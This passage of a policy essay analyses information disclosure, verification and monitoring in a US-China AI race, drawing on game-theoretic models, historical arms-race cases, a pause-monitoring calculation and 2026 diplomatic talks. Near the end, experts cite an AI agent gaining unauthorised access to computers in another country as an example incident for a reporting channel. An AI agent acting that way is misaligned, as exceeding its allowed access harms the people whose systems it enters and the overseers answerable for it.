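| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

Open information makes the race safer when the capability gap between the teams is wide and more dangerous when it is narrow. In this example, three pairs in four are too close for the leader to choose full safety, so openness raises the average risk. If the teams didn't even know their own capabilities, both would choose full safety and the risk would be zero. Openness can help when there is less enmity. At an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent with open information, compared with 78 per cent with private information.

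The same formulas show why a strong team might object to disclosure. With an enmity of 1, a team with the maximum capability of 2 is certain to win safely if capabilities stay private. If they become public, its chance of a safe win falls to 75 per cent, because it may have to cut corners to beat a close rival. Teams in the lower half of the capability range have the same average prospects whether capabilities are private or public.

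However, a leader that is far ahead loses nothing in this model when its rival learns the size of the lead, since the rival can't catch up. If such a leader objects to monitoring, it has to be for a reason the model leaves out, such as the risk that the rival will copy its work or attack it.

#### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the higher score always wins. In their version, a state's chance of winning is

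1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead is its score minus its rival's, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 2, and a 98 per cent chance when *m* is 20.

In the model, open information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In one plotted case, with an enmity of 0.9, it becomes riskier when decisiveness (*m*) exceeds about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time. When luck matters more, close rivals gain too little from cutting corners to make the danger worthwhile.

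Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as researchers learn what success requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily to win. On this reasoning, reporting capabilities would do the least harm early in an AI race and the most near its end, when a verifier would most want the reports.

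The historical examples suggest that secrecy can either restrain a race or worsen it. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. But secrecy made the missile race worse. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had four.

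These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one for each combination of a wide or narrow gap and public or private information. The missile case does suggest that an unverified boast can be worse than silence or proof. An accurate count would have shown the Americans that they had no gap to close. Trump's claim about the American lead could similarly alarm China without giving it a reliable idea of how far behind it is.

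### Warning, delay and thresholds

The declaration agreement that Daley proposes would let both sides keep developing AI, though the leader would give up surprise. It would benefit a leader that thinks its rival might make the next big advance. If the leader loses 20 units by announcing its own run and gains 60 from being warned of a rival's, it should accept when it sees more than a one in four chance that the next such run will be the rival's. A leader that is sure of staying ahead would refuse.

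Delayed reporting reduces the leader's loss from disclosure. In the earlier example of a secret capability, the state lost 90 units from immediate disclosure. With a six-month delay, it would lose only 30, because the capability would stay useful for nine months instead of the 12 it would last if kept secret. However, the rival would have less reason to join, because a report that arrives six months late may be no use as a warning.

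The parties could instead report only whether a system has passed an agreed threshold. A leader far above the threshold could hide the size of its lead, but the first report of a pass would still reveal when somebody reached that level. If the parties set the threshold at a level several developers have already passed, the reports would reveal little about the leader and give little warning of anything new.

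### Intermediaries, rewards and penalties

A leader might let a neutral body see information it would never show a rival. Daley suggests a panel that both sides trust, which would keep its methods confidential but publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. For their proposed chip guarantees, Aarne and Petrie describe an international body with a representative of each major bloc at every factory, and background checks to find staff with links to intelligence agencies.

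An intermediary helps most when it has nothing to warn the rival about, because it can then confirm that the leader is complying without describing the leader's work. If the leader makes a breakthrough, the intermediary can't both keep it secret and warn the rival about it.

#### Paying for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analysed a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing because either side can stop cooperating if the other breaks its promise. When technological leadership is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is within a certain range.

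This arrangement gives the laggard a direct incentive not to race. The leader faces less competition in return, but it has to find discoveries it can share without losing its lead. The United States managed this in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the locks were simple enough to describe without exposing sensitive details of the weapons. AI safety research can be harder to share this way, because some methods that make a model safer also make it more capable.

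A laggard could also offer a leader something unrelated to AI in exchange for disclosure. The September summit dealt with tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and American concerns about supplies of rare earths, which China exports. China could in principle offer better access to rare earths in return for reports on American AI. Such a trade might compensate the United States for a temporary loss of advantage, but hardly for giving up a lead that it expected to be decisive.

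#### Making refusal expensive

A penalty for refusing inspectors works best if honest hosts have less to protect than cheats. Suppose an inspection would do 30 units of harm to an honest host by exposing its secrets, and 90 units to a cheat because it would also expose the violation. With a penalty of 50 units, the honest host lets the inspectors in and the cheat refuses, so a refusal becomes strong evidence of cheating. If exposing the honest host's secrets would do 100 units of harm, the honest host would also refuse, and the penalty would punish it without getting the inspectors in. It might then leave the agreement or never join.

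Daley suggests consequences that increase in steps, such as extra inspections and then suspended access to the other country's markets. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows how the parties can stop a violator's allies from blocking a penalty. If one of the parties reported a serious violation to the UN Security Council, sanctions returned automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not block them. An AI agreement with this rule would need good evidence of violations, because a hostile state could otherwise use a false accusation to impose a penalty.

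### Could a leader promise not to use its lead?

A leader may be more willing to reveal its position if it can persuade rivals that it won't use AI to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise credible. They are concerned with a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let one country get its way in every important dispute and keep that power indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily give any country this advantage, but a rival that fears it could still attack first.

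Two problems make the promise hard to believe. Penalties that restrain a country today may mean little to it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Its intentions may also change, either because new leaders take office or power changes the existing ones.

Patell and Guest therefore doubt that the United States could reassure anyone just by spending money on peaceful gestures. An aggressive state that expected to gain 100 units from crushing a rival would spend 20 to look harmless first. If it instead deposited 120 units with a third party and stood to lose them by attacking, attacking would no longer be worthwhile. Patell and Guest call this kind of cost a reducible cost, because the state gets its deposit back by keeping its promise.

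One proposal is to use AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of its chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a country with overwhelming power might be able to take them back by force. The chips would also process American data on foreign soil, which again raises the fear of theft.

A stronger option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the harmful action impossible. A developer might build AI systems that can't or won't help attack another country, but nobody knows how to make a model refuse that reliably. The rival would also have to verify that the known systems have this limitation and that no secret systems exist. American secrecy about methods would make the first check harder, and the second might require outsiders to track much of the country's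 computing power. The guarantee therefore depends on the monitoring that the leader was reluctant to accept.

Patell and Guest propose that Congress receive fuller reports on weapons developed with AI, including those in the Defense Department's most secret programmes. They warn that announcing even a reassuring policy like this could suggest to rivals that new weapons are on the way.

They are more optimistic when the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, or whether it would misuse one, because modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. But capability reports could remove some of that uncertainty. If a report confirmed a very large American lead, China would need more reassurance, so a leader would do well to negotiate the promise before disclosing the lead.

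### A pause that gets harder to monitor

The value of monitoring also depends on how long a country has to respond after it discovers a violation. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates this response time for a pause in AI development between two countries. The calculation assumes that the follower is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from discoveries that spread from the leader. Those discoveries become less useful as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

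Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later therefore catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. If it starts cheating in month 24 of the pause, it needs only 5.7 months to catch up.

In Gan's example, each country receives 2.5 units if both pause, before paying for monitoring, and 1 unit if they race. A country that cheats receives 3.2 if the other does not respond. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its programme and both are racing again. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to pay for more monitoring to keep that chance at 32 per cent.

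| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1 unit)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after month 18.9. It could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never agree if it cost twice as much. At the original monitoring cost, they could extend the limit to month 25.5 by verifying that both do the same safety research, because a safer pause is worth more to them. Gan discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause for five years.

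A fixed reporting delay becomes more dangerous as the pause continues. A six-month delay would use up half of the available time at the start and all of it by month 24. The problem is worse when the two sides are nearly equal. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

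Gan's game includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the harm to security from exposed secrets. Coe and Vaynman blame this harm for the failure of so many arms agreements. If the harm from each unit of monitoring were half its resource cost, the agreement in Gan's game would last less than six months. If the two were equal, the total would double and the countries would never agree. Technology that reduces leakage could therefore help an agreement as much as cheaper inspectors would.

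The dates depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. He chose the payoffs for illustration. His threshold would deter a country that weighs costs and benefits, but 68 per cent of attempts to cheat would still succeed. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in his simulation a leader that waited until the scheduled restart would still reach the most advanced level of AI first.

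The threat to restart has to be believable too. In the main example, a country that discovers cheating gets 1 unit from racing and 0.6 from continuing to wait, so it would race. But Gan's simulation gives an immediate race an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. When he uses that figure in the game, the leader would rather wait than restart, and the follower knows it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

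### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far chosen terms that require little of the leader. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)).

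On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would continue when the two presidents met in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) lists the subjects he expected as testing methods, the incident channel and human control of AI. The list does not include verification. The later understanding on military decisions also has no public plan for monitoring.

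Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. He told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. In the race models, a gap that looks small enough to close leads both sides to cut corners. Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

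An incident channel avoids much of the leader's objection. Experts who spoke to VOA expected it to cover events such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, or an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. But even these reports could reveal a capability. If Washington warned Beijing that an American company's agents had broken into well-defended Chinese networks, Beijing would also learn that the company had built agents able to do it.
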